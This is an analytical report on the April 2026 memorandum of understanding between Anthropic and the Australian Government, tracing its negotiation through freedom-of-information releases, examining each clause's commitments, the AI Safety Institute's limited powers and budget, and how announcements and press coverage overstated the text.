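# The April 2026 memorandum of understanding between Anthropic and the Australian Government

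## The two parties, the National AI Plan and the signing in Canberra

On 1 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic and the Commonwealth of Australia signed a short, non-binding memorandum of understanding in Canberra on "collaboration on AI opportunities". It covers AI safety, data on how AI affects the economy, research, skills, and the data centres and energy that large AI models need. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder, signed for the company, and Senator Tim Ayres, Minister for Industry and Innovation and Minister for Science, signed for the Commonwealth. Amodei also met Prime Minister Anthony Albanese that day. The signature block of the *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) shows that Ayres signed on behalf of that department, which also published the country's National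 AI Plan and houses its AI Safety Institute.

Anthropic's own notice of the signing bears a different date. Anthropic (2026) dated it 31 March and wrote that the company had signed "today". Canberra was eighteen hours ahead of San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters, so it was still 31 March in California until six in the evening of 1 April in Canberra. The signed text has the Australian date. (The department and its ministers put out announcements too. In places the announcements go further than the text, and only the text carries signatures.)

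*'Better world'*, Wong and Shteyman's report for the Australian news agency AAP, described Amodei's public conversation at Parliament House that Wednesday. Reporters could watch it but news photographers could not, and Anthropic declined to comment on the ban. Amodei warned that AI could give surveillance states something like a panopticon, and said he did not want autocracies to become militarily stronger than democracies. When it signed with Australia, Anthropic was suing the Department of Defense of the United States, Australia's main ally. The dispute began when the company insisted on safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred US contractors from using its technology in military work.

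### Anthropic in Australia

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, an American type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. It makes Claude, a family of AI models that people use as a chatbot and businesses build into their own software. The strongest Claude models are frontier models, meaning they are among the most capable in existence, which is the main reason a government safety body would want an agreement with the company.

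The first statistic in the introduction to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) is that Australia ranks third in the world in Claude use, adjusted for population. By March 2026 Anthropic put Australia fourth, with New Zealand eighth. Both Australian rankings come from Anthropic's Economic Index, the company's published research on what people use its models for. The government therefore opened its case for Australia as an AI nation with a company's measurement of its own product, which does not show how much Australians use AI in general.

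Anthropic announced a Sydney office on 10 March 2026 (11 March in Sydney), three weeks before the signing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Expands Into Australia, New Zealand With Sydney Office* (2026) records. It was hiring for sales and external affairs roles there. Its large Australian customers already included Commonwealth Bank, the design software company Canva and the data analytics firm Quantium. Anthropic also said it was exploring ways to run its models on computers in Australia, at first through partners with existing facilities, because businesses and government agencies that must keep their data in the country had repeatedly asked for this. In the same announcement, it said its executives would visit at the end of March to formalise some partnerships and meet policymakers.

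The office officially opened in the week of 27 April under Theo Hourmouzis, general manager for Australia and New Zealand, who came from the data company Snowflake. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the local team would deepen its relationships with customers and research partners "while delivering on our commitments in the MOU". The team that sells Claude in Australia will therefore also carry out the company's side of the memorandum. This arrangement is common and not improper, but it is relevant when judging the company's conduct under the memorandum.

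### The National AI Plan

The memorandum exists because of the National AI Plan, the Australian Government's AI policy of 2 December 2025. The Plan has three goals. The first, capturing the opportunities, covers data centres, local AI companies and foreign investment. The second, spreading the benefits, covers AI adoption by smaller businesses, training for workers and better public services. The third, keeping Australians safe, covers harms, responsible practice and international rules. Each goal has three "actions", most of which gather up work that departments had already begun. The Plan has no legal force, and the department notes on the copyright page that the Plan does not commit the Commonwealth to any particular course of action.

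The government chose to rely on existing laws to regulate AI. *Keep Australians safe*, the safety chapter by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, states that established laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks and that each existing regulator keeps responsibility for its own field. For example, the medicines regulator oversees AI in medical device software, and enforceable industry codes under the Online Safety Act 2021 apply to some AI-related harms online. A Treasury review had found that consumers have the same protections for AI products as for ordinary goods. The argument for this approach is that most of these laws apply regardless of the technology, and that a health or finance regulator knows its sector better than a new AI body would.

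Laws of this kind, though, mostly apply once somebody uses an AI system and something goes wrong. None of the measures in the chapter would oblige a developer to show a new model to the government before release, or to share its own test results. Australia had earlier been heading towards firmer rules. Dudley-Nicholson recalled in *AI on a budget*, a June 2026 AAP report, that the government had announced an advisory body in 2024 which people expected to develop mandatory "guardrails", and that the Safety Institute replaced it. However, the government wrote in the Plan that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary, and in November 2026 it announced that it would legislate mandatory standards.

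In the meantime, the government had two ways to learn about frontier models from the inside, the new Safety Institute and the "collaborative arrangements" it had promised in the Plan to enter with leading AI and technology companies.

### The Safety Institute

Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, announced the institute on 25 November 2025, a week before the Plan. Ayres told reporters that Australia had committed to it at an international summit on AI safety in Seoul in May 2024, and that he expected the institute to be running early in 2026.

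The best evidence on how the Department of Industry, Science and Resources built the institute is its *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of ministerial briefings released with many passages removed after a freedom of information request. In November 2025 officials wrote that parts of the monitoring and international work were already in place, but that recruiting staff and buying computer systems would take several months. They planned to have in-house testing of frontier AI working by 30 April 2026. A February 2026 briefing gave April as the month the whole institute would become operational. According to this schedule, the institute was only just opening on the day Anthropic signed the agreement to hold technical exchanges with it, and its testing capability may not have existed yet.

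The institute is a branch within the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division, and not a separate agency. According to the February briefing it has four teams:

- Emerging AI Risks, which tracks new developments and reported harms.
- Technical AI Safety Evaluation, which tests advanced systems hands-on and does related research.
- AI Risk Advisory, which advises agencies and regulators and deals with outside experts and the intelligence agencies.
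- AI Regulatory Engagement, which handles requests from the rest of government and keeps track of whether the responsible regulators have acted on a risk.

In the Plan, the department divides the institute's subject matter into "upstream" risks, which lie in what a model can do and how its developer built and trained it, and "downstream" harms, which people suffer when somebody uses a system. The institute can learn of downstream harms from regulators, complaints and the press. Developers hold much of the information about upstream risks, so an agreement with a company could help most there. The institute's *About us* page lists collaboration "under memorandums of understanding with frontier AI labs" among its sources of expertise, along with the Australian Signals Directorate (the government's cyber and signals intelligence agency), the national science agency CSIRO, and an international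 network of similar institutes through which Australia has taken part in several joint tests of AI systems.

The institute's budget is small. In the 2025-26 mid-year budget update, the government gave the department 29.8 million Australian dollars over four years for the institute, and 7.9 million a year from 2029-30. Dudley-Nicholson, who gives the four-year total as 29.9 million, reported that only 3.5 million of this fell in the first financial year, which leaves roughly 8.8 million for each of the next three. She compared the budget with 120 million a year for the UK's equivalent, about sixteen times the Australian annual average, and 50 million over five years for Canada's. Senator David Pocock, an independent, pressed Ayres on the comparison at a Senate hearing in June 2026. Ayres called the funding "substantial" and said the institute would get stronger over time. In July, the ADM+S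 Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, also questioned whether the money was enough given how fast AI is developing.

Kate Conroy, a philosopher who had led AI work at the Royal Australian Air Force, became the institute's head in the weeks before the June hearing. The government did not publicise her appointment. Ayres told the senators that the department was still recruiting. There is no headcount in the report of that hearing or on the institute's website, and the only description of staff on the website is "in-house technical specialists".

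In July 2026, six ministers, including Rowland and Wells, announced in a joint release, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, that the institute had started safety testing of frontier systems and had set up research partnerships with CSIRO. They did not name the systems or publish results. The institute's first publication, released in August, was a report on the risks that arise when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) deal with agents from other organisations. The department had commissioned it from an outside body, the Gradient Institute, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026).

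The institute cannot compel a company to do anything. According to the February briefing, it "is not a compliance or enforcement body" and "has no statutory powers", so if a developer declines to hand over a model or a set of test results, the institute has no legal means of its own to insist. Ayres and Charlton (2025), in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, had promised that it would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", but a week later the Plan used weaker wording, under which the institute would advise the regulators who enforce the law. The regulator that the government proposed in November 2026 would have penalties at its disposal, but it would be a separate body. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the institute would stay in the department and carry out the independent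 assessments of models.

### What a memorandum of understanding is

A memorandum of understanding is a written record of what two or more parties intend to do together. Governments sign them with companies, universities and other governments (Australia has one on AI with Singapore). Australian courts decide whether such a document is binding by asking whether the parties intended to create legal obligations, and some documents with this title have turned out to be contracts. Careful drafters therefore state the parties' intention outright. The text Ayres and Amodei signed is "intended as a statement of intent" and "not intended to have legal effect". Neither side can sue the other for failing to do what it describes, and there is no penalty for withdrawing.

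Governments have practical reasons to accept such a weak instrument. It needs no legislation and, if no money changes hands, no tender. It also leaves a government free to sign with the company's competitors or to regulate the company itself. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *About the arrangements* describes the agreements under the Plan as free of financial commitments and procurement preferences, and as a way of "signalling intent" and building relationships. The absence of these commitments and preferences matters more than usual with Anthropic, which sells to Australian businesses and has an obvious interest in selling to the public service.

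The memorandum was partly a signal to investors. In *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*, Ayres and Charlton (2026) presented it as the first arrangement under the Plan and as proof that Australia was "open for business" to investment that fits its priorities. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said in its own notice that it also hoped to influence how AI develops globally and would consider similar arrangements with other leading companies. It later signed one with Microsoft.

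Wong and Shteyman reported criticism from Toby Walsh, a professor of computer science at the University of New South Wales, on the day of the signing. Walsh said that safe models from Anthropic would not be enough if those of Google, OpenAI and everybody else were not safe too. Further agreements, which the department had invited, could partly address this concern. He also urged the government to put real funding into AI instead of relying on a non-binding memorandum. That criticism is harder to address, because another memorandum of the same kind would add neither money nor obligations. The Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies, welcomed the agreement, though its chief executive, Elizabeth Whitelock, said that such partnerships "must be anchored in national priorities".

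## How the memorandum was negotiated

Andrew Charlton met Anthropic in the United States on 11 August 2025. This is the earliest meeting listed in *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), the brief that ministers received for the day of the signing. Officials did not record what Charlton and the company discussed, and the memorandum may not have come up. The government and Anthropic had discussed it by mid-November. On 1 December, a senior adviser to Ayres emailed Anthropic an embargoed copy of the National AI Plan and mentioned a chat "a couple of weeks ago about the MOU". The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released this email in August, with other correspondence between ministers' offices and the company. The government was therefore already talking to Anthropic about a memorandum when it announced on 2 December that it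 would seek arrangements with leading AI companies.

The government was also talking to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Charlton's chief of staff, Candice El-Asmar, arranged a meeting with OpenAI for 17 November and copied in Simon Writer, who later led the department's talks with Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic received embargoed copies of the Plan on the same day. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) removed much of the substance from this correspondence before releasing it in June, so it is unclear how far the talks with OpenAI got.

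### Drafts and deadlines

Late in 2025 the department sent the rest of the government draft memorandums for Anthropic and at least one other company. On the evening of 3 February 2026 Jessica Foote, a general manager in the department, asked for any "redline objections" (points another department could not accept) by close of business on 5 February. Her email went to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2026), which released it, and to the Treasury, the Digital Transformation Agency and officials responsible for finance, home affairs, employment, communications and infrastructure. These officials had already commented on an earlier version, and Foote told them that only minor changes had followed, some of them to match a letter of authority from Prime Minister Albanese. The letter gave Ayres and Charlton written authority for the talks.

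On 6 February El-Asmar sent the text back to Anthropic. She wrote that the government had accepted the company's changes "with only two minor exceptions" and was testing a new clause, 5.3, on which she wanted Anthropic's opinion. In the signed text, clause 5.3 covers collaboration with the Australian Public Service, the federal civil service, including help with "priority use cases" for AI. The government added the clause to the draft, but Anthropic would like to sell to government agencies, and the emails do not show which side first raised the subject.

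By 11 February the text had in-principle support across the government, and El-Asmar wrote that only formal approvals remained. The two sides had considered announcing the memorandum at the AI summit in India that month but were moving away from the idea, partly because the news might get lost at a large event. El-Asmar mentioned 2 March as a good alternative and then suggested late March, when Amodei planned to visit Australia.

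Charlton and Amodei met at the Imperial Hotel in New Delhi on the afternoon of 18 February to discuss Anthropic's investment plans and move the memorandum forward. According to the schedule, Charlton came to this hour-long meeting straight from a half-hour meeting with an OpenAI executive at the summit venue.

### What each side wanted

*Bilateral* (2026), released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the aims officials gave Charlton for New Delhi. Officials wanted major investments from Anthropic that would benefit Australia and add to the energy supply. Charlton was to ask whether the company would repeat in Australia the promises it had made in the United States about paying for grid connections and new power generation. He was also to find out Anthropic's concerns about Australian copyright law and seek a commitment to work with Australia on the safety and security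 of frontier AI. The department removed the matching list of what Anthropic wanted.

The brief for 1 April (MB26-000140) lists what each side wanted. The government wanted to encourage Anthropic to invest and operate in Australia "in line with our national interest", to recognise the signing, and to stress the importance of managing AI's effects on the economy and society. Anthropic wanted to discuss Amodei's views on how AI was developing and opportunities for investment in Australia. The department removed a further item from Anthropic's list. Safety collaboration is no longer among the government's stated aims, perhaps because the agreed text already contained a clause on it. It does appear in the talking points, in which officials suggested that ministers call the memorandum "a good start" and promise to turn intent into action on investment, safety and research.

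Anthropic's own emails fit this description. Michael Sellitto, its head of global affairs, wrote to Treasurer Jim Chalmers on 17 March that the company looked forward to working with the government on AI safety, national security and the spread of AI "in line with Australian values", and to exploring opportunities for computing capacity. The Australian Treasury (2026) released the letter with its brief for Chalmers. To get Amodei heard, the company had proposed in February an event for 75 to 100 people at Parliament House and a private question-and-answer session for members and their staff, besides the meeting with Albanese. The ministers' diaries allowed twenty minutes for that meeting.

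At least one of Anthropic's wishes, greater certainty about copyright law, is missing from the released version of the ministers' brief. The Lawyer Mag's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* describes a Treasury note according to which the company's proposed US$15 billion investment depended on that certainty.

### Writing in the Expectations

The text had broad support in February, but officials reopened it in March. The government was about to publish its Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers. On 11 March, Writer asked Sellitto to discuss how the memorandum could recognise these expectations.

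They met at 9.30 the next morning, and the department was barely ready. At 9.36 a senior official approved the approach to take with Anthropic and asked colleagues to let Writer share the Expectations at his discretion. At 9.47 another official urgently requested a copy of the document, which arrived at 10.03. A note of the meeting, released in September in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Anthropic AI MOU* (2026), records that the department promised to send Anthropic the draft but set no date.

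The negotiators settled on one sentence, clause 3.3, in which Anthropic supports the Expectations and "will align its Australian operations" with them. None of the Expectations appear in the memorandum, which kept the text short and avoided a special set of conditions for one company. It also meant that in mid-March the department was asking Anthropic to endorse a document that the government had not finished. The Expectations came out on 23 March, nine days before the signing. The risk to the company was modest, because the department had consulted it while writing the Expectations. Chalmers said on the day of the signing that the new rules had been factored into the agreement, as reported in The Nightly's *Anthropic seals new multi-billion dollar deal with Albanese government*. The memorandum contains no sum of money, despite that headline.

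### The confidentiality deed

On the evening of 13 March Writer sent Anthropic two documents under the subject line "Updated MOU and Confidentiality Deed for further discussion". A deed is a formal legal document that binds the people who sign it even if they receive nothing in return. If the parties signed this one, their promise to keep each other's information secret would be enforceable, although their promise to work together would not. This combination makes sense because a developer is unlikely to give officials unpublished findings about its models, or plans for a data centre, without some protection, which a statement of intent does not provide. The released emails do not describe the deed's purpose or the information it would cover.

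In June the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released a longer chain of emails between Writer and Anthropic, with the names of the documents removed. One email in the chain has the same time as the message of 13 March, once California time is converted to Canberra time, so the chain almost certainly concerns the memorandum and the deed. On 25 March Writer attached a document marked "mutual", with new comments from the Commonwealth, and another marked "Anthropic - March 2026 (Final)". Most likely, the memorandum was finished a week before the signing and the deed, which would bind both sides, was not. The chain ends on 26 March, and it is unknown whether the parties ever signed the deed.

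### A "head agreement"

In the ministers' brief, officials wrote that the memorandum would operate "like a 'head agreement'", with more detailed arrangements "possibly negotiated" later between Anthropic and the relevant departments. They gave AI safety and the use of AI in the public service as examples. Treasury officials used the word "umbrella" for the same idea. In government purchasing, a head agreement is usually a contract that sets general terms so that agencies can place individual orders without renegotiating them. The memorandum names subjects but sets no such terms. Its closing paragraph permits separate arrangements on those subjects and states that neither side has committed to any.

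Eight or more parts of the government could clear the text of about two pages quickly because it required no money or staff from them, and officials could adapt the same form for other companies. But the memorandum leaves most of the work for later. For example, the details of what the Safety Institute will receive from Anthropic would be in a subsidiary arrangement, if there is one. The department wrote a two-page paper entitled "Anthropic AI MOU – Engagement Architecture", presumably about how the two sides would deal with each other, but removed all of its contents before releasing it.

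Formal approval came late, through an urgent submission asking Ayres to agree to the text, which was released with another copy of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026). The department needed his decision by 29 March so that the parties could sign on 30 March and announce the agreement on 1 April. The submission's reference number begins with "MS25", which suggests that officials had opened the file in 2025. In a brief for Chalmers cleared on 30 March, the Treasury wrote that Ayres and Charlton "are negotiating" a memorandum that "may be signed" on 1 April. Either some points were still open or, more probably, the Treasury had not heard that the text was final.

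The plan to sign before the announcement changed. In a separate brief for the head of the department, officials wrote that Ayres would sign at the meeting with Amodei on 1 April and that the department would publish the text on its website, which it did that day. The released part of this brief gives no reasons for publishing. Publication lets outsiders judge the agreement by comparing each clause with later events, which they could not do with a confidential arrangement signed under the memorandum.

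### The unsigned copy and the published text

The September release includes a complete copy of the memorandum with blank spaces for the signatures and date. All the numbered clauses and the disclaimers about legal effect, procurement and future arrangements match the version that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published on 1 April, down to a misplaced hyphen in "small to-medium-enterprises". The department changed some capital letters, dropped the block at the top that names the parties, added headings above the disclaimers and the signatures, and filled in the names and the date.

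The match shows that nothing of substance changed after officials prepared this copy. It reveals little about the bargaining, because the copy is undated and already contains the sentence on the Expectations, which suggests that it comes from the last weeks of the talks. To see what each side gave up, a reader would need the February draft, Anthropic's edits to it and the version with tracked changes that Writer attached on 25 March.

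### What the departments removed

The departments marked each removal with a section number of the Freedom of Information Act 1982. The grounds most relevant to the negotiation are these:

| Ground (section of the Act) | Examples of what the departments removed |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant to the request (22) | Names of staff; most of the discussion of the memorandum in the June email chain |
| Harm to national security or international relations (33) | The "Sensitivities" part of the ministers' brief; one agenda item for a one-hour meeting on AI safety |
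| Legal professional privilege (42) | Part of the urgent submission to Ayres |
| Information given in confidence (45) | Passages on Anthropic's investment plans; two three-page documents in the September release |
| Commercially valuable information (47) | Another three-page document in the September release; much of the OpenAI correspondence |
| Deliberation within government (47C) | The "Engagement Architecture" paper; an item on the list of what Anthropic wanted |
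| Operations of an agency (47E) | Pages of the urgent submission |
| Personal privacy (47F) | Names of Anthropic employees |
| A company's business affairs (47G) | Attachments to the ministers' brief |

For the last four grounds, the Act requires an agency to release the material unless disclosure would be against the public interest. The grounds in sections 33 to 47 have no such general test, so a person seeking more of the record has a better argument for the release of the "Engagement Architecture" paper than for the release of information that Anthropic gave in confidence.

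Some of the gaps have more to do with the scope of the requests than with secrecy. The department released the June email chain in response to a request about copyright, so it cut what it considered irrelevant to copyright, including the names of the memorandum and the deed. Both names are legible in the September release, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes in its disclosure log as documents about the Safety Institute.

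Agencies also made different decisions about what to black out on the same page. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026) is a copy of the ministers' brief that includes one sentence the industry department had removed. In that sentence, officials reported that Anthropic had placed Australia "high on its list" of places to build data centres, as it looked beyond the United States to democracies that share its values. This is close to what Anthropic had said publicly about its interest in Australia, and the other blacked-out passages do not necessarily hide anything more dramatic. Some of the missing material would still change how one reads the memorandum, above all the two edits that the government refused and the security advice that the Department of Home Affairs supplied in March.

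## What the text commits each side to

The memorandum that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published has thirteen numbered clauses under five headings, followed by a closing statement on its legal status. Anthropic is the subject of five clauses. Another five have no subject and open with phrases such as "drawing on" or "explore opportunities". They depend on clause 1.4, in which the parties "intend to cooperate and align efforts in the following ways", so it is unclear who would do the work. The Australian Government is never the sole subject of a clause. It joins in the shared intentions but does not promise any staff, money or faster approvals.

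Since neither side can enforce the text, the verbs are the best indication of how firmly a party means to act. The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Australia’s practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments* is the standard official guide to such wording. It shows what Australian officials are used to, although it covers memorandums with foreign governments and so did not apply to this one. Officials write "will" where a treaty would use "shall", and they regard the result as a political commitment that creates no legal rights or duties. "Will" is therefore about as firm as a non-binding text gets. Anthropic's memorandum uses it in three clauses, one of which commits the company only to "explore".

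### Clause by clause

The opening clauses are mostly background. In 1.1 the two sides share a positive view of what AI could do for economic growth, science and public services, provided that people use it responsibly and in line with "shared values". In 1.2 they describe Australia as well placed to shape frontier AI in its region and the world. Clause 1.3 is about Anthropic alone, which "is committed to upholding Australia's laws and values" to keep its "social licence for investment", meaning the public acceptance a company needs besides its formal permits. Australian law already applies to Anthropic's business in Australia, so the clause adds only "values", which the memorandum does not define. Clause 1.4 introduces the areas of cooperation. The wording resembles the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*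 (2025), in which the British government and the company wrote of a "shared intention" to work together.

Clause 2.1, on safety, covers "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety and security institutions, including the Safety Institute, to promote a shared understanding of new AI capabilities, opportunities and risks. It contains nothing about access to models, tests before release or the results of Anthropic's own tests. "Collaborations" is broad enough to include all of these, but much less would satisfy the clause. For example, an agenda released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources shows that officials planned a one-hour safety discussion with Anthropic, with fifteen minutes for the company's testing and monitoring methods. That meeting alone would count as a technical exchange. The department had wanted a commitment on safety in February, but this became a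 joint intention.

In 2.2 Anthropic "will also explore opportunities" to expand in Australia and to collaborate with research institutions, including on AI safety research. Anthropic could explore these opportunities, decline them, and still have kept this promise. It had announced its Sydney office three weeks before the signing, so the expansion was already under way.

Clause 3.1 covers "drawing on" the Economic Index to study AI's effects on productivity, the economy and society, especially in natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services. It does not require Anthropic to supply anything beyond what it already publishes. Read narrowly, the clause requires little, since Australian Treasury officials had already drawn on the Index two days before the signing, when they quoted it in their brief for Chalmers.

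In 3.2 Anthropic "recognises the importance" of more generating capacity and more power lines in Australia, with an emphasis on "firmed renewables" (wind and solar power with storage or other backup to keep supply steady). It also "welcomes opportunities to engage" with the government on planning. Neither side promises to build or pay for anything. In the ministers' brief, officials wrote that Anthropic "extends" its American promise on grid costs to Australia, but that promise is not in the memorandum. Anyone who wants to hold the company to it has to rely on Anthropic's other public statements and on the Expectations.

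The firmest promise is in 3.3, where Anthropic supports the Expectations and "will align its Australian operations" with them. No other clause combines a named party, a direct verb and a published document that outsiders can use to check the result. However, "align" is looser than "comply", and the memorandum does not define "operations". The missing definition matters because Anthropic planned to begin in Australia by using other companies' facilities. According to the ministers' brief, the United States was the only country where Anthropic was building its own data centres. If rented capacity is not an Anthropic operation, the clause may cover little more than an office for some time. The Expectations may also gain force because the Australian Treasury planned to build them into its screening of foreign investment, which would mean investors had to take them seriously with or without a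 memorandum.

Clause 4.1, headed "Promoting supply chain security", covers forecasts of the infrastructure that frontier AI will need in Australia and the region, and collaboration on "sustainable solutions" that could make Australia a regional hub. Despite its heading, the clause contains nothing about chips or their suppliers.

Under clause 5.1, on startups, research, education and training, the work "could include" collaboration with the National AI Centre, which helps businesses adopt AI, and the Future Skills Organisation, which works on vocational training. "Could include" is the weakest wording in the memorandum because it only gives an example.

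Clause 5.2 has two parts of very different strength. In the first, Anthropic "intends to take steps towards ensuring benefits" for local industry and researchers through access to its infrastructure. A step that produced no benefit would still fulfil that intention. "Infrastructure" might mean Claude's programming interface, or computing capacity in some future Australian data centre. In the second, the company "will promote and support skills development for workers". "Will" is firm, but the clause doesn't specify how much support, and a free online course might be enough.

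The last clause, 5.3, is the late addition on the public service. The parties are to "explore opportunities" to support the government's plan for AI in its own agencies by building skills, identifying practical uses, and "ensuring Anthropic models reflect democratic values". Because the parties agree only to explore these opportunities, "ensuring" does not promise a result here. The memorandum does not define democratic values and provides no method for testing a model for them.

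### The closing statement

Under its last two paragraphs, the memorandum is a statement of intent without legal effect. It gives Anthropic no preference in government purchasing, grants or regulatory decisions, and leaves the Commonwealth free to deal with other companies in the same way. It does not oblige either party to make any further arrangement, though they may.

The words on purchasing are necessary because clause 5.3 has Anthropic helping agencies decide what they need AI for, which could otherwise appear to give it an advantage when those agencies buy AI. The statement rules out formal preference, but Anthropic would still learn what the agencies want, and a careful official would give its competitors the same information. The statement also means that Anthropic cannot cite the memorandum as a reason to approve a data centre or change copyright law. The government gives no matching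 assurance that it will not treat Anthropic worse than other companies, but a regulator would need a lawful reason to do that anyway.

According to the Department of Finance's glossary entry *Memorandum of understanding (MOU)*, an MOU sets out "the working relationship, expectations and responsibilities". Anthropic's memorandum sets out many expectations but very few responsibilities.

### What is missing

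The memorandum commits no money and sets no dates or targets. It names no contact for either side and contains no reporting duty, review provision or end date.

Some of these gaps are ordinary, since the model memorandum from the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade has no budget or end date either. But the model provides for amendment by written consent, termination with six months' notice and the settlement of disputes by consultation, and Anthropic's memorandum lacks all three. Legally this hardly matters, because either side can stop at any time. In practice, the work could stop without the public, or even most of the government, finding out, because neither side has to give notice.

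The most serious omission is a reporting requirement. Neither party has to tell the other, Parliament or the public what it has done. Anyone assessing the memorandum must piece together the record from press releases, Senate hearings and freedom of information disclosures.

The two sides may have settled some of this elsewhere. In February El-Asmar wrote to Anthropic that the government would arrange meetings on the role of the Safety Institute and its "engagement model", according to emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The brief for the head of the department has a heading "Next steps for collaboration", but everything under it is blacked out. The withheld "Engagement Architecture" paper may well name contacts and a schedule of meetings. The parties could easily have published a version of these arrangements. A paragraph with one contact on each side and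 a yearly public statement of what the parties had done would not have made the memorandum any more binding.

### The text and the announcements

In its notice of the signing, Anthropic called a commitment to work with the Safety Institute "central to the MOU". It said it would share its findings on the capabilities and risks of new models and "participate in joint safety and security evaluations". The memorandum contains neither promise in those words. Both are compatible with clause 2.1, since a joint evaluation is a kind of collaboration, but they are more specific and firmer than the clause. Anthropic also compared the arrangement to its work with institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, where it said "early access" had helped governments. It did not expressly promise Australia early access, and the memorandum does not use the phrase.

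The notice and the memorandum also differ on the Economic Index. Anthropic wrote that "under the MOU" it would share Index data with the government to help track the adoption of AI and its effects on workers, whereas clause 3.1 covers only drawing on the Index. The notice also includes 3 million Australian dollars in API credits for four research institutions and a separate program of credits for startups, neither of which is in the memorandum. The credits fit the aims of clause 5.2, but Anthropic announced them on its own and could have done so without signing the memorandum.

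Anthropic made these extra promises publicly and in its own name, so they are useful to anyone judging the company. But they come from Anthropic's description of the deal, which the government did not sign.

The ministers' release is more cautious on most points. Ayres and Charlton wrote, accurately, of Anthropic's "intent" to work with the Safety Institute and of "options for future collaboration" on skills and public services. On data centres, they welcomed a commitment to align "any future Australian operations" with the Expectations, which is narrower than clause 3.3 because the clause also covers what Anthropic already does in the country.

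The memorandum secures no investment in the energy grid or anything else, although Ayres said in the release that the government and Anthropic were "securing investment into Australia's energy grid". Anthropic said only that it was "exploring investments" in data centres and energy. Ayres may have been describing what he hoped would follow, but a reader would reasonably take his words to mean that the company had agreed to invest.

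The notice from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources is the closest to the text. It lists what Anthropic "will" do, using verbs such as "explore" and "help" that keep most of the original caution, but it turns joint activities into tasks for the company. For example, the parties intend to forecast infrastructure needs together under clause 4.1, while in the notice Anthropic will help to "understand future infrastructure needs". The department may have understood that Anthropic would do most of the work, but the signed text does not settle who will.

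Several news reports attributed what Anthropic had announced to the memorandum itself. *Albanese government reaches deal with $550b AI giant* said the memorandum committed Anthropic to joint safety evaluations. Wong and Shteyman wrote that the company would take part in evaluations "under the agreement", and IT Brief Australia described the arrangement similarly. A complaint that Anthropic had skipped a joint evaluation would have to rest on the company's announcement, not the memorandum.

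### The "$555bn deal"

The memorandum has no monetary value and includes no financial commitment to energy. *Anthropic and Albanese shake hands on $555bn deal*, in the trade publication Mediaweek, wrongly reported an "agreement valued at $AU555 billion" and "financial commitments to renewable energy infrastructure".

The figure was Anthropic's reported value. *AI Giant Anthropic Signs Up to Australia's Data Centre Ground Rules* (Mizen, 2026), published in The Australian Financial Review on the morning of the signing, described the memorandum as being between "the $US380 billion ($555 billion) tech giant and the government". The mistake probably began when someone attached the number to the agreement instead of the company. Another article from the newspaper, attached to the Australian Treasury's brief for Chalmers, reported that investors had put US$30 billion into Anthropic in February at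 a price that valued the whole company at US$380 billion. Other reports converted this to 537 or 550 billion Australian dollars, depending on the exchange rate.

The Nightly reported a "multi-billion dollar deal" without giving a figure, and Anthropic's investment proposal was separate from the memorandum. Anthropic's notice stated a total for only one item of Australian funding, the 3 million dollars in credits. Mediaweek's figure was 185,000 times that amount.

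### Was a loose text a good idea?

A loose text is quicker to agree on than an enforceable one, because lawyers have to check every word of an enforceable document for risks. The government and Anthropic signed the memorandum within about five months of their first known discussion of one. The binding confidentiality deed was probably still unfinished when the memorandum's text was final. A contract covering safety testing, economic data and data centres together could have taken far longer.

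The government also did not yet know what to ask for. The Safety Institute was only just opening and the Expectations were nine days old, so officials could hardly have specified which models the Institute would test or how. A precise text would have required a lot of guesswork, and changes in the technology would soon have made parts of it obsolete. Officials could leave the details to later arrangements on particular subjects, negotiated by the people who would do the work. This is a good argument if those arrangements are made, but the closing statement does not oblige either side to make any.

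Critics thought Australia had settled for too little. *Experts Warn Australia Against Settling for Handshakes in AI Data Centre Negotiations* (2026), an opinion piece published in The Australian Financial Review the day after the signing, called the result "a non-binding handshake". It argued that every major AI company wanted Australia's land, electricity grid and political stability, and that the government should use this to obtain enforceable commitments. The government does have that bargaining power, and it kept most of it. It granted no approval, contract or change in the law, and it can still set conditions when a company wants to build. It did give Anthropic a public endorsement while the company was in a legal dispute with the American government, and it could perhaps have asked for more in return.

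Merchant (2026) argues in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, that Australia cannot build frontier models itself and so depends on American companies for access to them. She recommends memorandums with the leading American developers that include terms of access. Anthropic's has none, so it gave Australia no basis for even a political complaint when the company restricted access to its Mythos Preview model in April, the month of the signing. Anthropic withheld the model from general release because of its hacking abilities. According to Merchant, the company first gave access to the US Government and a small group of mostly American firms, and admitted Australian organisations only later.

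In June the US Government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, and the company suspended access for everybody. Even a contract with Anthropic would probably not have protected Australia from such an order, so Merchant also wants an agreement between the Australian and US governments.

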